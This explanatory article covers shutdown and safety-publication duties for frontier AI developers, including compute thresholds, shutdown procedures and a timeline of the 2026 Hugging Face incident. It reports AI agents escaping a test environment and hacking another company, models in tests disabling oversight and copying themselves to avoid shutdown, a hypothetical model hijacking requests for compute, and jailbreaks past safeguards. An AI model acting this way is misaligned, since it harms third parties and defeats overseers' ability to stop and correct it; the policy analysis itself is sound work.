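# Emergency shutdown capability and public safety statements as required duties for frontier AI developers

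## What the two duties are and why they were proposed

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Each law that regulates these companies sets its own numerical test for which ones it covers. Since 2024, proposals to regulate them have repeatedly included two duties. The first is to keep a shutdown capability, which is the technical and organisational ability to promptly stop a model or cut off access to it. Headlines usually call this a "kill switch". The second is to publish how the company manages safety.

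The shutdown duty is like a building owner's duty to maintain an escalator's emergency stop button. The button limits the injury if a scarf gets caught, though it can't prevent that from happening, and the owner has to keep it working even if nobody presses it for months. The publication duty is like requiring a school to send parents its safety plan before a class trip. Parents can check who carries the first-aid kit and what the teachers will do if a child goes missing, and they can object before the bus leaves.

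The shutdown duty might matter when an AI developer learns that a criminal group is using its model to break into hospital computers. The publication duty would have applied months earlier and usually concerns two kinds of document. A safety framework explains how the company identifies, measures and limits severe risks across its models. A transparency report, which companies often call a system card or model card, covers the capabilities, tests and safeguards of a single model. Many developers already write such documents, mostly voluntarily. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, 12 companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

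### Weights, training and inference

A shutdown can stop several different things, which are easier to tell apart with some knowledge of how a model is made. Today's leading models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. During training, the model works through an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses.

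Inference means running the trained model to produce answers or actions. The model is stored as a very large set of files, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run it.

A developer can halt a training run, halt inference, or leave the model running and cut off some or all of its users. The differences matter because companies also run models internally, sometimes well before any public release, and closing customers' accounts would not stop that internal use.

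### Hosted and open-weight models

Users of a hosted model send their requests over the internet, and the weights stay on servers run by the developer or its cloud partners, so one company can stop the model for everybody. Anthropic received a government directive about two of its models at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. The same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it announced that it was removing access for all users.

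An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer can take down its own download page and stop any copy on its own servers, but it cannot stop the copies on other people's machines. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of such models as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" after release. But publishing weights also allows more open research and testing, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) acknowledges, and it helps people and companies that could never afford to train their own model.

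If someone steals a hosted model's weights and runs them elsewhere, the developer can't shut down that copy either. This is one reason lawmakers have counted the theft of weights as a critical safety incident, meaning a serious event that a developer must report by law.

### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Shutdown is a crude measure, and from day to day developers rely on safeguards, which keep a model from helping with harmful requests. Anthropic describes three in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, smaller AI systems that check conversations as they happen and block requests or answers that look harmful. Finally, they review past use for patterns of abuse and may close an account if they find them.

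A developer that sets its classifiers to miss fewer harmful requests will also block more harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 to catch many requests that were probably harmless, including some from programmers doing ordinary security work.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour that was hardly dangerous to begin with, while a "universal" jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that attacks have become harder, but that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into small steps. Both recommend layers of safeguards, so that a request that gets past one may still be stopped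 by the next.

Most of these layers depend on the developer hosting the model. Classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, and a person who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Refusal training carries over when the weights are downloaded, but further training can undo it. So safeguards are easiest to remove from the models that a developer cannot shut down.

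### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse means that a person deliberately uses a model to cause harm. Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of its developer and operator in a way they cannot readily stop. Public debate often treats both as "dangerous AI", but a misused model may be working exactly as its developer built it, while loss of control can cause harm that nobody wants.

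The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the state bill *SB 53* (2025) separates malicious use from malfunctions, and it classes loss of control as a malfunction, alongside more mundane failures such as false answers and bias. Its example of misuse is a classroom exercise at MIT that tested whether chatbots could help people without specialist training create a pandemic. Within an hour, the students had bypassed the safeguards and had a list of four candidate pathogens, with instructions for making them. Written instructions are still far from a working weapon, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that it is difficult to assess how much practical barriers, such as getting hold of materials, still hold people back.

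Two cases from the summer of 2026 illustrate the difference between people misusing a model and a model acting outside its developer's control. The June suspension of two Anthropic models arose from a fear of misuse. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and the government was concerned about what people might do with it. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own using tools such as a web browser) had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

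The July incident was much closer to loss of control than to misuse, though it may not meet the strictest definition. OpenAI's test prompted its models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The agent therefore had instructions to attack something, but not to attack another company. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "loss of control" for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", and it judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. The report used evidence published before December 2025, more than half a year before the agent reached Hugging Face.

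What a shutdown can achieve depends on whether the problem is misuse or loss of control. In cases of misuse, the developer can often act against a single account. Shutting down the whole model also interrupts its lawful users, and a determined attacker may move to a different model. In a loss of control, the model itself has to be stopped, and the shutdown may not work. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, raises that doubt in a statement accompanying *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Chaudhry writes that in controlled tests, advanced models tried to disable their own oversight and to copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown. Behaviour in a constructed test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, but it explains why the proposals would require a shutdown capability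 that works in practice, and not just a promise to switch off.

### Why lawmakers pair the duties

Developers would publish safety statements before anything has gone wrong, so that people outside the company can judge whether it is prepared. A published plan does not stop harm by itself, so the second duty is to be able to shut a system down after something goes wrong and limit the harm that follows. The shutdown capability does not replace the statements, because a developer could have a working switch without having tested for a danger or being able to notice one in time.

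Publication can also make a developer's shutdown capability easier to check. Outsiders cannot see whether a developer is able to stop its models, and without some disclosure they may find out only in an emergency. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed requiring developers to state whether they could shut down a model under their control. The committee added that this would not require them to have that ability.

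The June suspension showed another connection between the two duties, because whoever decides on a shutdown needs some basis for judging that the danger is serious enough. Anthropic complained afterwards that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a new jailbreak. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, since it had just withdrawn its newest models from customers for more than two weeks. Still, it has begun drafting such a standard with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, whose researchers had found the jailbreak.

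The two duties respond to what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the "evidence dilemma", a term it takes from an earlier edition of the international report. Rules based on thin evidence may be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave a society unprepared when a model suddenly becomes much more capable. The duties are one way to act early without settling every question first, since a developer can remain free to build and sell a powerful model as long as it can stop the model and explain its precautions.

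Critics answer that even this is premature and could hold back innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a different objection when he vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that contained both duties. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That objection applies equally to a shutdown rule and a publication rule, since both must define which companies they cover. Newsom did not reject the underlying idea, writing in the same message that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

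Supporters sometimes make a commercial case for the shutdown duty. In the announcement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network compares a shutdown capability to the brakes that let drivers go fast. On this view, developers that can reliably stop their systems will win customers that others cannot. Beall's organisation backs the bill, and the announcement contains no evidence that customers behave this way. The sponsors give a simpler reason, which is that no existing rule requires developers of powerful models to keep a working means of intervening.

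Lawmakers have sometimes put the two duties in separate texts. After the veto, California turned to publication. Then, on 23 July 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced one bill centred on shutdown, the AI Kill Switch Act, and another centred on transparency and audits, the FRONTIER Act. Supporters of both pointed to the Hugging Face incident. Lieu's office presented it as proof that models can "go rogue" and need an off switch. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes Rep. Erin Houchin as saying that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

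### The main events, 2024 to 2026

Of the measures below, only SB 53 is a law in force. The Seoul commitments are voluntary, SB 1047 failed, and the two House bills are proposals.

- 21 May 2024: Sixteen AI companies signed up to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul, in what the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records as an agreement that further companies later joined.
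- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026.
- 12 June 2026: The US government placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users until the government relented later that month.
- 21 July 2026: OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reports the company called an "unprecedented cyber incident".
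- 23 July 2026: House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act.

Neither House bill had passed by late November. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Lieu would be better placed to do so because House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, have elected him chair of their caucus.

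## Which developers and models the rules cover

These duties apply only to companies that meet a law's definition of a covered developer. Lawmakers have built those definitions from three kinds of test. An operations test sets a minimum number of operations (additions or multiplications) used to train a model, usually 10²⁶. A cost test sets a minimum cost for that computing. A company test sets a minimum for revenue or AI spending, so it can exclude small firms however large their models are.

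All three are stand-ins for danger, which nobody can measure before a model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives the usual reason for starting with computing power: larger training runs have made models more capable, and many of the new capabilities, such as automated hacking, can also do harm. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, so it knows whether a law will apply. The paper also advises regulators to update such thresholds and combine them with other measures.

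### The thresholds in each law

Besides measures from California and Congress, the table includes New York's RAISE Act, which is much like SB 53, and the EU AI Act, which sets extra duties for general-purpose models it classes as posing "systemic risk". Where a row has both a model test and a company test, the rules apply only to developers that meet both.

| Law or bill | Status | Model test | Company test |
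|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing | None |
| SB 53 (California), frontier developer | In force | Over 10²⁶ operations | None |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | In force | Same | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended, large frontier developer | Enacted | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
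| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | In force | Over 10²⁵ operations | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House) | Proposed | Over $100 million of computing | At least $500 million in revenue from the technology in the previous year |
| FRONTIER Act (US House), frontier developer | Proposed | Over 10²⁶ operations | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large | Proposed | Same | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
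| FRONTIER Act, very large | Proposed | Same | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |

Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, groups it with the California and New York laws as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The revenue test in SB 53 was a late addition. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a minimum of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups, and the final law raised it to $500 million. A smaller company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations still has to publish a transparency report when it releases the model, but only large developers have to publish a safety framework.

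The FRONTIER Act extends this idea to three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the ones below it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, the bill measures a company together with its affiliates over the preceding 36 months. A developer therefore can't drop a tier by moving its research budget into a subsidiary.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has no operations test. It can cover a company that runs a model, or a system that incorporates one, and offers access to others, even if the company did not train the model. A software firm that built its product on another company's model could therefore have to keep a shutdown capability if it earned $500 million from that model. The revenue must come from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. Read literally, this would exclude a newly released model until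 the following year, unless regulators treated successive versions as one technology.

### Converting operations into dollars

A worked example shows how the operations test compares with the cost test. Assume that each chip performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is about 40% of the theoretical maximum of Nvidia's H100, a common training chip. Assume also that renting one chip for an hour costs $2. Then:

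- 10²⁶ operations ÷ 4×10¹⁴ operations per second = 2.5×10¹¹ chip-seconds
- 2.5×10¹¹ chip-seconds ÷ 3,600 = about 69 million chip-hours
- 69.4 million chip-hours × $2 = about $139 million

10²⁶ operations and $100 million are roughly the same threshold only at about these prices. At $4 an hour the run costs $278 million, and at any price below $1.44 it costs less than $100 million. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) required a model to exceed both thresholds, so cheaper chips would gradually have removed models from its coverage even if developers trained them in exactly the same way.

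The cost also depends on the number format, because chips work faster when they store each number less precisely. Halving the precision of an H100's arithmetic roughly doubles its speed, so the same 10²⁶ operations would then take about 35 million chip-hours and cost $69 million. SB 1047's text counts "integer or floating-point operations" without distinguishing them by precision.

On the original assumptions, $100 million buys about 7.2×10²⁵ operations, so the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold would be somewhat lower than that of the laws that use 10²⁶. If the price fell to $1 an hour, the threshold would be higher, at 1.4×10²⁶. The Secretary of Homeland Security would choose the price under the bill, whereas SB 1047 let each developer make a reasonable estimate. The AI Kill Switch Act also refers to computing used to "develop" a system, not just to train it. If that includes failed experiments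 and test runs, the bill would cover models whose final training run cost far less than $100 million.

### The Claude models below the threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). These figures cast doubt on the operations test.

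Anthropic very probably remains a covered developer, because a company needs only one model above the threshold and Kaplan wrote "most", not "all". A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong discussion thread, guesses that the Fable and Mythos models are above it and several Opus models are below. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each model separately. On Kaplan's figures, SB 53 does not require a report for most of the 2026 Claude models, nor would the FRONTIER Act. A competitor that trained only models like these would not count as a frontier developer under either text.

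The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would cover a model trained with 5×10²⁵ operations. The AI Kill Switch Act might not cover that model, because its training run would cost about $69 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has made a better model with less computing. It used less to train GPT-5 than the earlier GPT-4.5 because it was getting better returns from post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* by the research group Epoch AI. Until then, most developers had spent about 100 times more computing on the first stage of training than on post-training. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next generation to use more again, so GPT-5 is not evidence that training runs will keep shrinking. It does show that a model can be more capable than its predecessor and still fall below a fixed computing threshold that the predecessor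 exceeded.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of how much computing the company uses for training have usually been too high. This complicates enforcement, because an outsider who suspects that a model has crossed 10²⁶ operations cannot easily check. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have directed the state's Attorney General to prefer definitions that people outside the company could verify. Revenue and total spending are easier to verify, at least for companies that publish audited accounts.

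### How later modifications count

Developers usually keep training a model after the first run, so SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act add the operations from later modifications to the original total. If a company trains a model with 8×10²⁵ operations and later adds 3×10²⁵, the total is 1.1×10²⁶ and the model is covered, though neither step would have been enough alone. A company that keeps improving one model for years may cross the threshold with a fairly small update.

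This doesn't bring the Claude models back under the rules. backslashN reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on X that the company's figure already includes post-training.

Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) would have become responsible for a new covered model if the extra training took at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result would have counted as a derivative of the original. A small firm that adapted a large open-weight model for its own customers would therefore not have taken on this responsibility.

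Some computing may not count toward the thresholds. A developer can use a large model to write training examples for a smaller one, or train the smaller model to imitate the larger one's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that regulations often leave out such work, although it can use a lot of computing and make the final model more capable. A company that does all of this itself may still be covered because of its large model, but a second company that trains on that model's answers might stay below every threshold.

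### Who can change the thresholds

Fixed numbers age quickly in this field, and the laws differ in who can correct them:

- SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the operations figure from 2027. The $100 million minimum would have stayed, adjusted only for inflation, so the agency could not have extended the law to cheaply trained models.
- SB 53 leaves changes to the legislature, with a state department making recommendations each year. An earlier draft let the Attorney General update the definition, but not add developers with fewer resources or those well behind the frontier.
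- The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to amend the threshold, and also to designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions every year, after considering the burden on small businesses and what the models can do.
- The FRONTIER Act would let a new official in the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them.

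The FRONTIER Act's rule works well if dangerous models always need more computing than the previous year's models. Kaplan's figures suggest they could instead need less over time, and under the bill only Congress could respond. The bill would stop states from imposing their own new duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, so a state could not fill the gap with a lower threshold.

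AB 1, a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026, would lower SB 53's threshold to 10²⁵ operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's detailed reading of the bill. The bill followed a review of AI safety that the state published in November.

### Developers and models left outside

The AI Kill Switch Act covers only technology that a company makes available to third parties. It would not cover a model that its developer uses only for its own research, even if that model were more capable than anything on sale. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the threshold, whether or not it sells the model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers also extend to internal use.

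The AI Kill Switch Act explicitly exempts anyone who runs or offers a model solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The revenue test would already exclude nearly all of them, as well as a company that gives its model away and earns little from it. It is also unclear whether the bill covers open-weight models, because it refers to access through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", which may not include a page for downloading the weights.

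Revenue thresholds can also miss young companies. A laboratory could raise several billion dollars from investors and train a leading model before it has any customers. It would escape the AI Kill Switch Act and the upper tiers of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. SB 27, a second California bill from December 2026, avoids this by basing its financial test on spending alone. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained a model using more than 10²⁵ operations.

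Neither House bill exempts foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act would apply to any company in "interstate or foreign commerce", and the EU AI Act applies to any company that offers models in the EU, wherever it is based. Enforcement is harder when a company has no staff or assets in the country. A foreign developer that publishes weights but sells little may also not meet a revenue test.

A law that covers a company may still not apply to a particular incident there. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, California concluded that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

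### Whether coverage should be narrow

The main argument for narrow coverage is that broad rules would burden small companies and regulators. A company with billions in revenue can hire people to write safety frameworks and test a shutdown procedure, but the same work might take up much of a startup's time. Broad rules could therefore protect the largest companies from competition. A low threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Regulators might spend much of their time on models no longer near the frontier.

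The counterargument is that small developers will later be able to build models that only large developers can build today. An older projection by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had the cost of training a model to any given level of capability falling about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold each year. At that rate, a model that costs $139 million to train now would cost about $35 million next year and $139,000 in five years. As costs fall, Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that smaller models might be just as dangerous, becomes stronger.

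SB 27 combines a low operations threshold with a high spending threshold, which answers much of the complaint about startups and keeps a rich developer covered when it learns to train with less computing. But it would not cover a small company that cheaply reproduces a dangerous capability a few years later. Covering that company would require a test of what the model can do, and somebody would have to run the test before knowing whether the law applied.

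## How a shutdown works, from the first warning to the restart

A shutdown involves several steps besides switching off the model. Staff at a developer covered by these rules first have to notice a problem and decide that it is serious enough to act on. After stopping the model, they have to confirm that every copy has stopped, preserve the evidence, and either restart the model or replace it.

In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) worked out such a process for AI developers, adapting it from how companies respond to computer break-ins. They proposed that developers prepare restrictions ranging from suspending one user to full shutdown, and match the response to the danger. They wrote only about hosted models because they considered most of these restrictions unenforceable once a developer has published the weights.

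### How long a shutdown takes

A shutdown can only prevent harm that has not happened yet, so its value depends on the delay:

total delay = detection time + decision time + execution time

Detection time runs from the start of the dangerous activity to the first alert. Decision time runs from the alert to the order to stop, and execution time runs from the order until the last copy has stopped.

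Suppose a criminal group starts using a hosted model to break into hospital computers. The developer's monitoring raises an alert after three days, managers take six hours to agree on a shutdown, and engineers need 30 minutes to carry it out. The misuse lasts 78.5 hours in total, and detection takes up 92% of that time. Halving the detection time would save 36 hours, far more than the 30 minutes saved by making the shutdown instant.

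How well a developer carries out a shutdown matters more when someone else has already found the problem. When Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026, a government directive had settled most of the decision before the company began.

Sometimes people cannot decide fast enough to stop a system. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law professor's study of how dangerous systems are halted, gives the example of an AI agent that sells its owner's investments faster than the owner can read the confirmations. Only an automatic limit set in advance would help in that case.

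### Detecting a problem and deciding to act

Developers can learn of a problem from their own monitoring, from repeated tests of a released model, or from users, outside researchers and journalists. They must also choose how sensitive the automatic alerts should be. If the alerts go off too easily, staff start to assume each one is false, a problem security teams call alert fatigue. If an alert restricts the model automatically, a false alarm also cuts off customers needlessly.

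Even after a clear warning, people often don't stop a system. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm from a public database and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. Many of these cases involved harms such as deepfakes and fraud, so the figure doesn't measure how frontier developers behave. Aviation is a closer parallel, since pilots have training, clear rules and a working alternative. They are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but a study Perez cites found that they do so only about 3% of the time.

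AI developers have less guidance than pilots. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. One threshold for misuse, in an example from O'Brien and colleagues, is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer would then call an emergency meeting, keep the model available only to customers whose work is critical to safety, and move everyone else to an older model.

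A developer also has to decide in advance who can order a shutdown. In one scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, a model starts giving unrelated answers at 1 a.m. because one running copy is hijacking other users' requests to gain more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most customers once unsatisfactory answers pass 3%. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that there was a hack, but it does not yet know that the model is responsible, and the chief executive is asleep. The written plan allows the team's leader to order a full shutdown without waiting for the chief executive.

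How much of this to automate depends on the kind of incident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as several AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow. These would work like the rules that pause trading when a stock market crashes, and operators could reset them quickly. For an AI system that deliberately works against its operators, the paper recommends a planned series of stronger measures that people authorise one at a time, because the system may adapt to each. The same reasoning applies to misuse, since human attackers also adapt.

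### The range of actions

The main options differ in which part of the system they touch and in how much they leave running.

| Action | What the developer changes | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one account | Its servers reject that customer's login or access key | The model, for everyone else |
| Slow the service | Its servers cap the number of requests or actions per hour | The full model, at a lower volume |
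| Disable one capability | A filter blocks one type of answer, or engineers disconnect a tool such as a web browser | All other uses |
| Return to an earlier model | Its servers send requests to the previous version's weights | The service, usually with weaker performance |
| End all inference | Engineers remove the model from every server that runs it, including internal ones | Copies outside the developer's control, and tasks that other software has already accepted |
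| Halt a training run | The chips stop updating the weights | All models already in use |

The right measure depends on how the harm happens. A cap on requests can slow a disinformation campaign that needs thousands of messages, but it does little against somebody who needs a single answer about a pathogen, so a filter suits that case better. Returning to an earlier model helps only if that model lacks the same weakness, and a jailbreak may work on both.

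O'Brien and colleagues also describe a case where the smaller measures fail. Attackers use a leaked model to write jailbreaks against a company's hosted model, faster than the company can block them. The company considers keeping the service open only for a list of trusted customers, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

Much of the necessary technology already exists. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use and found that the technical basis for 15 of them was in commercial operation at major providers. This assumes the company running the model cooperates. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself.

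Companies have responded to incidents both by withdrawing a model and by changing how it behaves. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to real incidents, includes a milder example. After criticism of how ChatGPT treated users in distress, OpenAI changed the chatbot's answers to personal questions and added reminders to take breaks.

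Halting a training run affects no customers, and the cost is easy to estimate. Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and can resume training from the latest one. Suppose a run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each and saves a checkpoint every hour. Stopping it loses at most an hour of work, worth $200,000, but leaving the chips idle costs another $4.8 million a day. A short pause for an investigation is therefore cheap for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, but a pause of several months would add hundreds of millions more.

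Cutting the electricity to a data centre is a poor substitute for these measures. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that authorities would first have to find the building where the system is running. In two recent events, data centres that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power.

### Stopping every copy

A developer may run the same model in several cloud companies' data centres, and some partners may hold their own copies of the weights. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep a record of who has access to each model, who holds a full copy and where it runs. Without this record, engineers could miss a server during a shutdown because they don't know it is running the model.

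Internal copies of the model, such as checkpoints that researchers are testing, keep running after the developer cuts off customers. The developer needs a separate way to find and stop these copies, especially since internal tests sometimes run without the usual safeguards.

Engineers can confirm a shutdown by sending test requests through every route to the model and checking that no server still has the weights loaded. Since some models have interfered with shutdown in tests, the confirmation should not depend on anything the model reports about itself.

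AI agents are harder to stop because they act through other software. As Perez explains, a model told to send an email only produces a request, and a separate program with access to the email account sends it. Revoking that program's password will stop further emails whatever the model produces. But the developer, the customer and the cloud company may each control a different part of the system, so that nobody can stop all of it. Tasks the agent has already scheduled may also run after the model is shut down.

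Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause damage. Perez compares agents to chemical plants, where operators shut down equipment in a set order because cutting the power immediately could cause an explosion. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records might leave some in the old system and some in the new one. Giving it a few minutes to finish would avoid this, but if the agent is stealing the records, the delay would let it take more of them.

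Some customers have no fallback. If an emergency service uses a model to sort incoming calls, people could die if the model is shut down. O'Brien and colleagues suggest agreeing beforehand on a replacement, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They would have contracts specify the replacement and give the developer the right to restrict the model in an emergency. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) also advises organisations to plan for a shutdown.

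Customers may also want their own switch, because they cannot unplug a system that runs on someone else's computers. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the technology lawyer Nikki Bhargava reports that some companies already ask AI suppliers for such a switch in their contracts.

The more customers depend on a model, the more reluctant its developer may be to stop it. Tay and Galactica were withdrawn within a few days of release, so few businesses had built anything on them. A developer that withdraws an established model may have to pay refunds and could lose customers to a competitor that keeps a similar model running.

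### Preserving evidence and restarting

Before anyone deletes or repairs the model, staff need to save its exact version, its settings and the records of what it did. The records should be kept where the model cannot edit them. Collecting evidence can conflict with a quick stop, because security teams sometimes leave an intruder's access open for a while to learn who the intruder is and what they want. That is reasonable when the intruder is looking through unimportant files, but hard to justify when a model is helping to attack a hospital.

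*Deployment Corrections* separates containment from remediation. Suspending the account of a user who is designing a pathogen contains the incident, but the next user can get the same help until the developer fixes the model. Gruetzemacher makes a similar point about loss of control, where operators who lift the restrictions before removing the threat will face the same threat again.

A developer should test a repaired model thoroughly before restarting it, ideally with outside experts. O'Brien and colleagues want an extremely high bar for restarting a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and in some cases the developer may have to retire it. They warn that a company can feel pressure to restart too early if its contracts guarantee a minimum level of service, and they suggest that these contracts include an exception for emergencies.

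### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's hacking of Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 shows how much time can pass before anybody orders a stop. The first reports described a single agent. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later found that about 700 agents had taken part, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's own technical report, published on 26 August, gives these dates:

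- 26 May: Agents in OpenAI's research environment reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed cases of this.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a test of hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- 5 July: After an outage, staff found that agents had compromised an internal service, and took it offline.
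- 7 July: OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- 8 July: Agents reached the internet again.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.
- 19 July: Another alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37.
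- 20 July: OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible and told Hugging Face. It made the announcement public the following day.
- 23 July: Staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family.
- 25 July: OpenAI stopped all training and inference of the main model and of models derived from it.
- 29 July: Staff found one more checkpoint from the same family still running, and shut it down.

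Detection took up more than four-fifths of the time between the break-in and the block on new tests. The agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, about 199 hours before the alert on 19 July. The decision to stop the tests took another five and a half hours, and OpenAI had blocked new ones by the end of 20 July. Even an instant shutdown on 19 July would not have protected Hugging Face, which had already stopped the intrusion itself.

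The alert of 27 June makes this look more like a failure of decision-making. OpenAI's staff received a warning two weeks before the break-in, investigated it and let the test continue. They may have found signs of hacking easier to dismiss because the test was supposed to involve hacking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes this as one of several missed warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

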